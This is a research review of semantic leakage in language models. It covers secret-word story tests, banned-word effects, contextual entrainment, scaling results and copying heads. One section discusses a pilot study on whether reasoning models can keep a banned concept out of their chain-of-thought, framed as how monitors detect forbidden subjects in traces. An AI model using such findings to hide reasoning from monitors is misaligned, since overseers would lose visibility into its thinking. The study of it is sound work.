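The 15 words form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. Holtzman and West used each pair four times, asking about each word with the stories in both orders, which gives 420 trials per model. Using both orders was sensible because some readers strongly preferred one position. DeepSeek chose the first story 76% of the time when only one order was used.

But each model wrote only one story per word in each condition, so the 420 trials come from 15 stories. Each story appears in 56 trials, as the right answer in half and the wrong answer in the other half. The 450 detection trials pair each of 15 stories that have a secret with each of 15 that don't, in both orders.

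Holtzman and West test significance as if the 420 answers were independent, like coin flips. They aren't. One story that happens to be full of lenses and staircases will help the reader in 28 trials at once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that if the scores within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the whole cluster counts as a single observation. For cases in between, *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard formula for the design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks the effective sample:

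DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of trials in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. We can group the trials by the word the reader was asked about, which gives 15 clusters of 28.

If GPT-5.4's reported rates for "entropy", "justice", "copper" and "bracket" are shares of those 28 trials, ρ is at least about 0.2. This lower bound assumes that the other 11 words all had the same score. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 27 = 6.4, so the 420 trials are equivalent to about 66 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.4 percentage points to about 6.2. GPT-5.4's 41.9% is then only 1.3 standard errors below 50%, which chance could easily produce, although the paper gives it a p-value below 0.001. Gemini's 44.6% was barely significant even before this correction, at p = 0.04. The claim that all seven models leak when told not to reveal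 the word is therefore weakly supported for these two.

The evidence for Opus is stronger. With the same ρ, its 78.1% would be about 4.5 standard errors above 50%. Even if each word counted as a single trial, the result would be roughly 12 right out of 15, and coin flips give a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time.

These corrections are rough and probably too lenient, because each trial also shares its second story with other trials. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) describes such data as overlapping clusters, with one cluster for every unit that appears in the pairs. There are also only 15 clusters here. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections need about 50, and with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 8–12%.

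Testing new words is more persuasive than any correction to the results for the old ones. Holtzman and West repeated the experiment with 15 common nouns drawn at random (including judge, ice, gear and banker) and with 15 words that each model chose itself. Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored between 60.0% and 69.5% with the random nouns, and between 62.9% and 78.1% with the chosen words. All of these scores are above 50%, though the random nouns leaked less than the original list for all four models.

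GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% and 32.6% on the new sets. Together with the 41.9%, that makes three scores below 50%, so a real reversal is more plausible than it was from one score. But GPT-5.4 was also the reader each time, so the reversal may partly reflect how that model reads. When other models read GPT-5.4's stories from the original set, Opus scored 43.3% and DeepSeek 50.0%. The simplest remedy would be to use ten or twenty stories per word.

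### Jokes, small models and decoys

Short jokes gave scores between 46% and 55%, which Holtzman and West describe as zero leakage. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus told the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms, and for the other four it told one about a librarian. So 61 of the 105 pairs were identical jokes, and no reader could do better than chance on those.

The prompt still affected the jokes. With no secret, Opus told the librarian joke all 15 times. When the prompt included a secret, Opus switched to the atoms joke in 11 cases, perhaps just because of the secrecy instruction. The forced-choice test can't detect this effect because the switch doesn't indicate which word was in the prompt.

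Length alone doesn't explain the difference between jokes and stories. Jokes with multi-paragraph setups leaked in some models (71.9% for Sonnet and 70.0% for DeepSeek), but five-paragraph essays, which are nearly as long as the stories, leaked only in Llama, at 71.4%. When its secret was "violin", Llama wrote about the enduring power of live music. Holtzman and West suggest that an essay's fixed structure leaves less room for a theme, although the models were free to choose the topic.

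Model size seems to matter a great deal. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the score was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But by default each model read its own stories, so the small models may have leaked themes that they were too weak to recognise. The choice of reader can change the score. Opus scored 86.7% on DeepSeek's stories, compared with DeepSeek's own 77.6%, while DeepSeek scored only 56.7% on Sonnet's. Holtzman and West tried outside readers only on stories from the five main models. Gonen and colleagues' results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also suggest that models of this size may leak at least a little. Having Opus read the small models' stories would help settle whether they do.

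In the last experiment, the prompt instructed the writer to avoid thinking about the secret by focusing on a second word, which it also must not mention. In Llama's writing, this decoy almost completely replaced the secret. The reader's score for the secret fell to 51%, while the reader identified the decoy 71% of the time. Opus and DeepSeek shifted partly toward the decoy, with scores for the secret falling by 16 to 19 points, and Sonnet hardly shifted.

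When the reader had to name words freely, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one concept or the other. The counts are too small to support that. If finding the secret and finding the decoy were independent, we would expect both in only about 1.4 trials, and there would be no such trials about one time in five by chance.

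### What a ban does by itself

Part of the effect might come from banning the word rather than from the word itself. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model describe scenes such as an arctic environment. They varied what the prompt said about a related concept, such as a white bear, and measured how similar the output was to that concept. This study also tests how the prompt affects the output.

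| Instruction | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|
| None | 0.275 |
| Don't mention the concept | 0.284 |
| Don't mention something unrelated, such as flowers | 0.299 |
| Include the concept | 0.395 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati emphasise the first two rows. In matched comparisons, banning the concept raised the text's similarity to it by a small but statistically significant 0.012, and they conclude that the concept still shapes the writing. The third row complicates that conclusion because an unrelated ban raised similarity even more. The text was therefore less similar to white bears when the prompt banned white bears than when it banned something unrelated.

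Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded outputs that broke the ban, but they kept outputs from the other conditions that mentioned the concept spontaneously, which were about 10% of those with no instruction and 12% of those with an unrelated ban. Excluding these too would probably widen the gap between the first two rows and narrow the gap between the second and third.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, measured the probability of the banned word itself. In most of the nine open models they tested, the word was more probable soon after an instruction not to mention it than after a long stretch of other text. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little or no rise. However, the instruction contains the banned word, so a tendency to reuse recent words would also make it more probable, an ambiguity that tests of themes avoid.

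### Banned words inside reasoning traces

A ban on wording can also leave its mark on a reasoning trace. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model a question together with its answer and had it write the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Some prompts told it not to reveal the answer until the end. They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the trace, and how much more certain the model became about each next token when it could see the answer:

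average over tokens of [H(without the answer) − H(with the answer)]

H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one stands out. Peng and colleagues rescaled both measures using reference texts. With the ban, the word score fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, while the dependence on the answer rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid saying it. The affected text is a trace, but the source is still the prompt. The model needed the answer because it had been asked to write a route to it, so the dependence isn't leakage.

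The closest parallel to the secret-word stories is a small pilot study that one researcher ran on a home laptop and posted online. It used 150 questions from CoT-Control, a test of how well models follow instructions about their own reasoning. Each question came with a word that a solution would normally use, such as "moles" in a chemistry problem. Two reasoning models, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered the questions under three conditions: an ordinary prompt, an instruction to avoid the word while reasoning, and an instruction to use it repeatedly.

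The researcher split each trace into sentences and replaced the word and its close synonyms with a placeholder. A separate embedding model then compared each sentence with a short one naming the concept. The distance between a step and the concept was

distance = 1 − cosine similarity(step, concept)

so a smaller number means that the step is closer in meaning.

All 150 of Nemotron's traces contained the banned word or a synonym, as did all but 14 of GPT-OSS's. The instruction to avoid the words also made almost no difference to the average distance. Differences between questions accounted for about 92% of the variation for Nemotron and 88% for GPT-OSS, while the instruction accounted for less than half a percent.

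The 14 clean traces had an average distance of about 0.90 from the concept, but the closest sentence in each averaged about 0.78. Sentences without the banned terms usually had distances of 0.89 to 0.90. The researcher concluded that the models had left out the word but not the idea.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares a trace's minimum distance with an average distance. The smallest of many varying distances will be below their average even without leakage. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences whose distances are normally distributed around 0.895, with a standard deviation of 0.04 (an invented figure). Its closest sentence would be at about 0.80 on average. A fairer baseline would be the distance of the closest sentence to an irrelevant concept in each of the same traces.

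### Leakage or staying on topic?

Even if the clean traces do come close to the banned concept, they may do so only because they are on topic. A model that solves a chemistry problem about moles without using the word still has to reason about amounts of substance. Yueh-Han Chen, a safety researcher at New York University, made this objection in a comment on the pilot study, arguing that the banned words were central to the questions, so any correct trace would be close to them. The dominant effect of the question is consistent with this objection.

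The researcher replied that the two explanations don't need to be fully separated. That is reasonable for monitoring, where the aim is to detect a forbidden subject from the meaning of a trace, whether or not the subject was necessary. But the explanations must be separated to identify leakage, because a step that the question requires is legitimate use, even if the model carefully avoids the usual word. The secret-word stories are more informative because a story can be written without involving the secret subject, such as a violin.

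We would test for leakage in a trace by banning a word irrelevant to the problem. If a model told not to write "violin" illustrated its chemistry with orchestras, the theme would have leaked. The researcher tried irrelevant banned words and reported, in reply to Chen, that the traces came no closer to them, with average distances staying at about 0.8 to 0.9. The reply gave no further details, and one sentence about an orchestra could easily go unnoticed in an average over a long trace.

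## How does leakage differ from reusing words already in the text?

Language models tend to reuse words already in the text, whatever those words mean. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. In the invented trace, it could explain a second mention of the beekeeper but not the mention of honey. It is easier to measure than leakage because researchers know in advance which words to look for. All the experiments below put the earlier text in the prompt, so none of them measures the effect of one reasoning step on another.

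### A word becomes likelier because it has appeared

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, gave contextual entrainment its name. They put a short context in front of a query and compared the logits for the next token with and without the context. For any token t, the change is

Δ_t = logit(t | context and query) − logit(t | query alone)

If t comes from the context and Δ_t is positive on average, the model shows entrainment. The experiments used four kinds of context. The examples below all use the query "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", whose correct answer is "orange".

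| Kind of context | Example | Context word tested |
|---|---|---|
| Related: a true fact of the same kind about something else | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant: a true fact of a different kind | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random: a single word picked by chance | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual: a false fact of the same kind about something else | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

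Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The context word's logit rose in every model. The next table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B with the first three kinds of context.

| Context | Change in the context word's logit | Probability of the context word | Change in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | +4.08 | 0.5% to 3% | +0.75 |
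| Irrelevant | +4.92 | 0.008% to 0.25% | −1.23 |
| Random | +4.01 | 0.03% to 0.35% | −1.17 |

A logit rise of 4 makes a word about 55 times as likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. Niu and colleagues report that a context word can become 10 to 100 times as likely. In the averages above, the probability rises about 6-fold for related contexts, 30-fold for irrelevant ones and 10-fold for random ones. But the starting probabilities are tiny, and even after the rise, the model would pick the random word only about once in 280 tries.

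The random words matter most for distinguishing entrainment from leakage. "Promotion" has nothing to do with the colour of mangoes, so meaning can't explain why it becomes more likely. Related contexts also didn't consistently produce more entrainment than irrelevant ones. The rise was larger for related contexts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 XL.

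Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment happens regardless of meaning, but that meaning affects its strength. They found that false statements had a consistently stronger effect than true ones. For example, when the query is about where Greece is, "Japan is in Africa" raises the likelihood of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raises the likelihood of "Asia". This effect isn't semantic leakage, because the affected word is already in the context.

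Entrainment also differs from a better-known kind of copying, in which a model continues a sequence it has seen before. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the model tends to write B. Entrainment doesn't need A to reappear. A single "Promotion" at the start of the prompt is enough to make the model more likely to write that word. In ordinary text, the two effects often occur together. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, used prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where the repeated sentence pattern makes the model more likely to answer "Tokyo" instead of "Beijing". In 76% of their test cases, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer without the extra fact, and adding the fact reduced its lead by at least 0.5 logits.

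Context can affect words it doesn't contain. In the last column of the table, related contexts raised the correct answer, and Niu and colleagues give an example of why. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football". When a sentence about people in Russia speaking Russian came first, it favoured "Spanish". The extra sentence contains neither "Spanish" nor "Argentina", but it makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language. I'd call that legitimate use, because the query is ambiguous without the extra sentence.

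### When the word itself is missing

As with the secret-word stories, an effect of meaning is easiest to see when the word is missing from the text. An early example comes from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Misra and colleagues found in 2020 that putting "airplane" in front of "I want to become a ___" made "pilot" more likely than adding no word or an unrelated word such as "table". Entrainment can't explain this, because "pilot" never appeared in the text.

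Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, compared repetition and relatedness in one experiment. Wang put 30 copies of a noun before a new sentence with a gap and measured the probability that the model would fill the gap with that noun, then replaced the copies with other material. The ranges below cover four models.

| Text before the sentence | Probability of the noun |
|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 4.2% to 26% |
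| Words related to the noun | 1.2% to 3.1% |
| Random words, 30 copies of "table", or nothing | below 0.1% |

Wang emphasises the gap between the first two rows, which suggests that repeating a word has an effect that mentioning related words doesn't. The gap between the last two rows matters more for leakage, because related words made the noun at least 12 times as likely as random words did, even though the noun was not in the text.

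The related words also raised the combined probability of the noun's synonyms to between 10% and 32%. This result is harder to interpret because the filler may have contained some of the same synonyms, which would then have become more likely through entrainment alone.

In the same experiment, more repetition did not always produce more entrainment. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability of the noun in the new sentence was 22.3% after 3 copies but only 6.5% after 30. When the gap came directly after the copies, the probability rose and levelled off in the three models Wang checked. Wang reports a drop from the peak in all 13 models with the gap in a new sentence, but this statistic can't be negative, because each word's peak is at least as high as its value at 30 copies. The average curve is better evidence, and it peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. Real text rarely contains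 30 copies of a word in a row, but a long reasoning trace may repeat a key term dozens of times, and we shouldn't assume that each mention makes the next one more likely.

An irrelevant sentence can also influence a model through both its words and their meanings. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, found that some of the attention heads that respond to such a sentence promote both its words and words associated with them. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by studying wrong answers given after irrelevant context. It attributes these errors partly to abstract classes, where the model first selects a kind of answer and then a particular one, so copying from the surface of the text doesn't account for all of them.

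### Copying in larger models

If larger models copied less, we could be more confident that an echo in their writing came from meaning. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested this in April 2026 with seven Cerebras-GPT models, which range from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They used the same four labels for their contexts as Niu and colleagues and fitted a power law to the change in the context word's logit:

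E(N) = a × N^b

Here E is the average change, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Entrainment falls as models grow if b is negative and rises if b is positive. They then repeated the analysis on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

| Context | b, Cerebras-GPT | Entrainment at 111M | Entrainment at 13B | b, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
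| Counterfactual | −0.33 | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.26 |
| Related | −0.13 | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.09 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.08 |
| Random | +0.22 | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.16 |

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies entrainment by 2^b. In Cerebras-GPT, this reduces entrainment by about 20% for counterfactual contexts (false claims) and increases it by 16% for random ones (stray words).

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger tendency both to copy patterns from the context and to filter out content that conflicts with what they learned in training. This filtering would catch a false claim but not a random word, which doesn't contradict anything the model learned. The researchers didn't test this explanation by looking inside the models.

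Kukreja and colleagues use the term "counterfactual contexts" differently from Niu and colleagues. In the earlier study, Niu and colleagues put a false statement about bananas before a question about mangoes. Kukreja and colleagues put "The capital of Germany is Munich" before "The capital of Germany is", so the context contradicts the right answer. A model has to know that the capital is Berlin to resist this context, and larger models know more facts. The fall from 9.69 to 2.30 therefore partly reflects greater knowledge. Random words give a cleaner measure of copying, and by that measure copying rose.

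About a third of the fall comes from a higher starting point. Without any context, the average logit of the false answer was 3.65 in the smallest model and 6.19 in the largest. With the false claim as context, it was 13.35 and 8.49. The difference between the two conditions is smaller in the largest model because the logit is higher without the context as well as lower with it. Kukreja and colleagues say that the logits of context words show no consistent trend with size when there is no context, but their figures for the false answers rise at every step up to 6.7 billion parameters.

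A single logit can also mislead because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Comparing the context word with the correct answer avoids this. In the random condition, the context word's logit rose relative to the correct answer's by 0.73 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and 2.18 in the largest. For related contexts, the relative increase fell from 5.71 in the smallest model to 0.55 in the largest. The opposite trends therefore don't depend on using raw logits.

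I would be more cautious about extending the power law to bigger models. Most of the change in Cerebras-GPT happened below 2.7 billion parameters. Between 2.7 and 13 billion, counterfactual entrainment fell from 2.46 to 2.30 and random entrainment rose from 1.76 to 1.97. Pythia kept changing over a similar range, so the flattening may be particular to Cerebras-GPT. Both families are also old, dating from 2023, and neither goes above 13 billion parameters.

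### From single words to whole sentences

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, June 2026) covers 26 mostly newer models from seven families. Liu and Chu scored whole sentences, using facts such as which country a city is in and opinions based on World Values Survey questions.

Their measure of entrainment asks how much more likely the model is to respond with the context sentence when that sentence is in the prompt. For example, the context might be "Paris is part of France." and the query "Which country is Tokyo in?" The response they score is then "Paris is part of France." With c for the context, q for the query and |c| for the number of tokens in the context, the formula is

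entrainment = (1/|c|) Σ_i log P(c_i | c, q, c_<i) − (1/|c|) Σ_i log P(c_i | q, c_<i)

The first term is the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens when the prompt includes the context, and the second is the average when it doesn't. The symbol c_<i stands for the part of the response before token i.

Their second measure, distraction, applies the same calculation to a response r that differs from the context:

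distraction = (1/|r|) Σ_i log P(r_i | c, q, r_<i) − (1/|r|) Σ_i log P(r_i | q, r_<i)

In this example, r could be "Tokyo is part of Japan." Liu and Chu call distraction a "neutral measure" because it can be positive or negative. If r is correct and the measure is negative, the context has made the right answer less likely, which is distraction in the everyday sense.

Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, entrainment on the factual sentences averaged 2.02. If the logarithms are natural, that makes each token about 7.5 times as likely, averaging over the tokens' log-probabilities. A six-token sentence would then be about 180,000 times as likely, though it may have been extremely unlikely to begin with.

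Part of this increase probably comes from the model continuing a sequence already in the context. Once it has written "Paris is part of", it has repeated four words from the context, where "France" came next. A sentence score therefore combines the effect of a word having appeared with the effect of its neighbours having appeared in the same order. This makes it a better measure of verbatim repetition than of the reuse of individual words.

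The contexts also changed what the models wrote when they answered freely. Without any context, the six models got 74.1% of the factual questions right on average. A true statement about something else reduced this to 55.9%, and a false statement about the subject of the question reduced it to 46.5%.

Liu and Chu studied the effect of size in 20 of the 26 models, from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. When the context was an opinion, entrainment fell as the models grew, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest (32 billion). Distraction, measured on a response that suited the query, rose from 0.06 to 0.27 between the same two models. This means the context made that response about 6% more likely per token in the small model and 31% more likely in the large one. In models of every size, the context still increased the likelihood of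 copying the context sentence by far more.

For a response that appeared nowhere in the prompt and didn't suit the query, distraction was about 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest model of each family and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu think larger models are better at picking up the topic and style of the context and favour responses that share them, whereas smaller models rely more on repeating tokens.

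### Why distraction isn't the same as leakage

Distraction is closer to leakage than entrainment is because the response is not a copy of the context, so exact repetition cannot explain the change in its probability. But distraction measures any change, whether or not the response is related in meaning to the context. For example, distraction would be positive if a sentence about bees made a sentence about tax law more likely, but this would not be leakage.

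The response can also share words with the context. In one of the factual tests, the context is "Paris is part of France." and the alternative response is "Tokyo is part of France.", which differs by a single word. Liu and Chu found that the sentences in such pairs raise each other's probability, sometimes by more than the context raises the probability of the correct answer. They call this counterintuitive, since a false statement can make a true one more likely. But entrainment would predict it, because the sentences share so many words.

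The opinion tests have a similar problem. The response that gained 0.8 to 1.0 answers the same question as the context but takes the opposite side. If the context opposes having immigrants as neighbours, the response supports it. The two statements share a topic, but they probably also share words such as "immigrants" and "neighbors". They also share a style, because GPT-5.4 wrote all the opinion statements. After one such statement, a model may predict another in the same format, which is arguably a sensible use of the prompt.

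We could separate leakage from other distraction by comparing two responses that have the same form and share no content words with the context. After a mention of a beekeeper, one response could count jars of honey and the other jars of paint. If distraction were 0.5 for honey and 0.4 for paint (invented figures), only the difference of 0.1 could be leakage, because the other 0.4 would have nothing to do with bees.

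The rise in distraction may still reflect a growing effect of meaning. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) examined how well language models distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones, and found that words related to the context mislead models of every size. Models with more training data seemed to rely more on relatedness, even as they got better at spotting large differences in typicality between events. This supports Liu and Chu's interpretation, though the mixed results on Leak-Rate and model size are a reason for caution.

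### Do the two scaling results conflict?

Two studies that only partly tested the same things reached seemingly conflicting results on copying. One found that copying grows with model size for some contexts, while the other found that it mostly shrinks.

| | Kukreja and colleagues | Liu and Chu |
|---|---|---|
| What they scored | Logit of one word | Average log-probability of a sentence |
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
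| True statement of the same kind about something else | Falls with size | Falls with size |
| False statement about the subject of the query | Falls with size | Rises slightly with size |
| Statement on another topic | Rises with size | Falls with size (opinions) |
| Random word | Rises with size | Not tested |

Liu and Chu agree with Kukreja and colleagues on true statements of the same kind, and the earlier figures from Niu and colleagues fit both papers. Entrainment for related contexts fell from 4.10 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 3.63 in the 13-billion-parameter one. For random words it rose from 1.89 to 3.91, as Kukreja and colleagues would predict. Liu and Chu didn't use random words, so their results can't contradict that rise.

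The two studies' results for false statements are opposite, even though both used statements that contradict the right answer. This may be because one scored the final word and the other scored the whole sentence. In "Tokyo is part of France.", only "France" makes the statement false, and the other words are as easy to copy as they would be in a true sentence. A decreasing tendency to write "France" would therefore barely change the sentence's average score. A larger model is also likely to give "France" a lower probability without context, so that probability has more room to rise when context is added. Scoring both the final word and the whole sentence in the same models would test this explanation.

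Results for statements on another topic are harder to compare. Kukreja and colleagues put plain facts such as "Dolphins are mammals" before questions about capitals or dishes. Liu and Chu put opinions before questions about other opinions, so their context and query had more in common. The difference in results could come from the material, the unit of scoring or the models, and we can't separate these factors using either study.

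Liu and Chu's measure can also fall as models get larger even if the larger models are more likely to copy. Suppose a small model gives the tokens of a sentence an average log-probability of −4.5 without the context and −0.6 with it, while a large model gives them −3.8 and −0.45 (invented figures). Entrainment falls from 3.9 to 3.35, yet the large model is more likely to repeat the sentence. Its gain is smaller only because it already gave the sentence a higher probability without the context.

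So I don't think we can say that large models have stopped copying words and that any echo of earlier text must come from its meaning. That inference would be especially risky for reasoning traces, which these studies didn't test. Liu and Chu turned off Qwen3's thinking mode to keep traces out of the text they scored, and the other models in these studies answered or continued a prompt directly. Liu and Chu came closest to testing a model reading its own reasoning when they gave each model its own earlier answer as context and asked the same question again. Average accuracy fell from 74.1% to 69.8%, but nearly all of the drop came from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, which went from 80.8% to 53.2%. The other five changed by 4 points or less.

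## Do copied words and carried-over meanings use different parts of the model?

They partly do. In some language models, one set of attention heads mainly copies exact tokens, and another mainly carries the meanings of whole words. Researchers found this by switching heads off and checking what the models could no longer do. This matters for leakage because when a model echoes earlier text, its output often doesn't show whether it copied the words or carried over their meaning. But all the experiments below used prompts, not reasoning traces, and none tested whether the heads that carry meaning also bring in irrelevant themes.

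### How an induction head copies

Induction heads are the attention heads that perform the sequence copying described earlier, in which a second A makes B more likely because B followed the first A. Ordinary attention heads learn to do this during training, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

Suppose a text mentions a waxwing (a bird), which the model splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Later the model writes "w" again.

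1. When the model first processed "ax", a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, copied information about "w" to the position of "ax".
2. At the second "w", the induction head attends to the position that holds this information, which is "ax".
3. The induction head raises the logit of "ax".

The process takes two layers because "ax" and the second "w" share no information until the previous-token head has copied information about the first "w" to "ax". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these two kinds of head are enough in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

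Contextual entrainment doesn't need an earlier token to reappear, so induction heads alone can't explain it.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores every token an induction head could have predicted. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads, but they could still learn tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. This weakens the view that induction heads underlie in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt) in general. Some researchers took that view because the heads appear abruptly during training, at about the time models get much better at in-context learning.

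### Finding two kinds of copying head

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that copy a whole word's meaning. Token-by-token copying can't turn "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", yet models translate such words easily. The idea of two routes comes from research on reading. After a brain injury, one patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school", so he could still reach the meanings of words but not their exact spelling or sound.

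The study covered four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote a string of random tokens followed by a name or word such as "waxwing", then repeated the random string and that word's first token, "w". In a second version of the prompt, they changed everything before the repetition, which left nothing to copy.

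They took one head's output from the first version, at the last random token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the second version. If "ax" then became more likely after "w", the head had carried information about a token two places ahead. A head that copies only the next token would have supplied "w". With c₂ as the second token of the word, the score for head h is

concept score(h) = average over 1,024 words and names of [P(c₂ with h's output inserted) − P(c₂ without it)]

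For the token score, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the very next token, r₁:

token score(h) = average over random sequences of [P(r₁ with h's output inserted) − P(r₁ without it)]

Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability by 0.0011, roughly ten times as much as the runner-up. Feucht and colleagues also checked whether these heads just copy several tokens at once. With random tokens, the largest effect on the token two places ahead was at most a third as large as with real words and names. Even so, ranking heads by such small effects could be noisy, so the tests on groups of heads are more convincing.

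Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into three tokens. When it was about to copy the word, its token heads attended to the first token and its concept heads to the last. Earlier research suggests that models store a whole word's meaning at its final token.

### Switching the heads off

Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a list of ten words and a second list of their counterparts, with the last one missing. Depending on the task, the counterpart was an English translation, a synonym, an antonym, the same word in capitals or the same word unchanged. In one version, the items were random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts. To switch off a head, they replaced its output with its average output on unrelated documents, a method called mean-ablation. The table shows the pattern for Llama-2-7b.

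| Task | Concept heads off | Token heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Putting words in capitals | Little change | Little change |

General damage to the model would not produce opposite results in the first two rows. The model can still copy English words after either treatment because it can use either route to copy them.

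The effect involves dozens of heads. When Feucht and colleagues switched off concept heads, the gap between translating and copying random tokens was widest with about 80 of them off, or 8% of the model's 1,024 heads.

They also moved the outputs of those 80 heads from one prompt to another. The first prompt asked for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child", and the second asked for the Chinese translation of a Japanese word with a different meaning. The model then answered the second prompt with "child" in Chinese, so the heads had carried the meaning but not the language. For some pairs of languages, moving the outputs of another group, called function vector heads, changed the output language but not the meaning.

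This fits an earlier observation that GPT-4o still answers "eucalyptus leaves" in English when the prompt mentions koalas in Chinese. But nobody has shown that such heads cause that answer.

The information that concept heads pick out also reflects relations between words. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used it for arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. They got the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% when they used the model's unprocessed internal states. Arithmetic based on token heads captured the forms of words instead, as in coding − code + dance = dancing.

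### Paraphrasing in place of copying

When Feucht and colleagues switched off the top 32 token heads in Llama-2-7b (about 3% of its attention heads) and asked it to copy a sentence, it often paraphrased instead. They tested it on a line about a narrator rereading his comments on a poet's work, which they put in the prompt twice to encourage copying. The intact model reproduced the line exactly. Without the token heads, it changed "in many cases" to "many times", dropped "not without pleasure" and rearranged the ending to "borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light".

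The model lost the exact order and some of the small words, but it kept most of the unusual ones, such as "opalescent" and "fiery orb". It kept them either because the concept heads carried those words whole or because the remaining token heads still worked. Llama-3-8b similarly rewrote a loop in a short piece of Python code as a more compact expression that did the same thing.

The other models' versions were less faithful. OLMo-2-7b had the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments. Pythia-6.9b had him find his comments "in general, true", which the original doesn't say. With only 16 heads turned off, Pythia copied the text almost word for word. Feucht and colleagues present these as examples and don't report how often models paraphrase. They chose to turn off 32 heads because the effect was clearest at that number.

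In the terms used here, a paraphrase is a restatement rather than leakage, because the model needed the original sentence for the copying task. Another output is closer to leakage. Llama-2-7b had to copy a vocabulary list that included "hospital", "visage" and "unlucky". With its token heads switched off, it wrote about a woman in hospital after an accident, with her face covered in bandages. Neither "accident" nor "bandages" was on the list. But example sentences naturally follow a vocabulary list, and we can't tell from one output whether switching off the heads made such associations more common.

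### How separate are the two routes?

The separation is clearest in the two Llama models. In OLMo-2-7b, switching off concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, switching off token heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the model's two routes may be partly fused because it was trained on far less text, 0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

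Even in Llama-2-7b, the contrast was weaker for single-token words. Some heads also seem to perform both functions. For example, the third-ranked token head attended to the ends of words as well as to the next token.

Some of the heads in Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues' 2026 study of irrelevant sentences don't fit neatly into either group, because they promote associated words as well as words from the sentence itself. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. In a test with 128-token sequences, the rest of such a model had only 4 induction heads at 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the copying component still copied random sequences better. Where copying happens therefore depends on how a model is built and trained, and a list of heads from one model may not apply to another.

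### The heads behind entrainment

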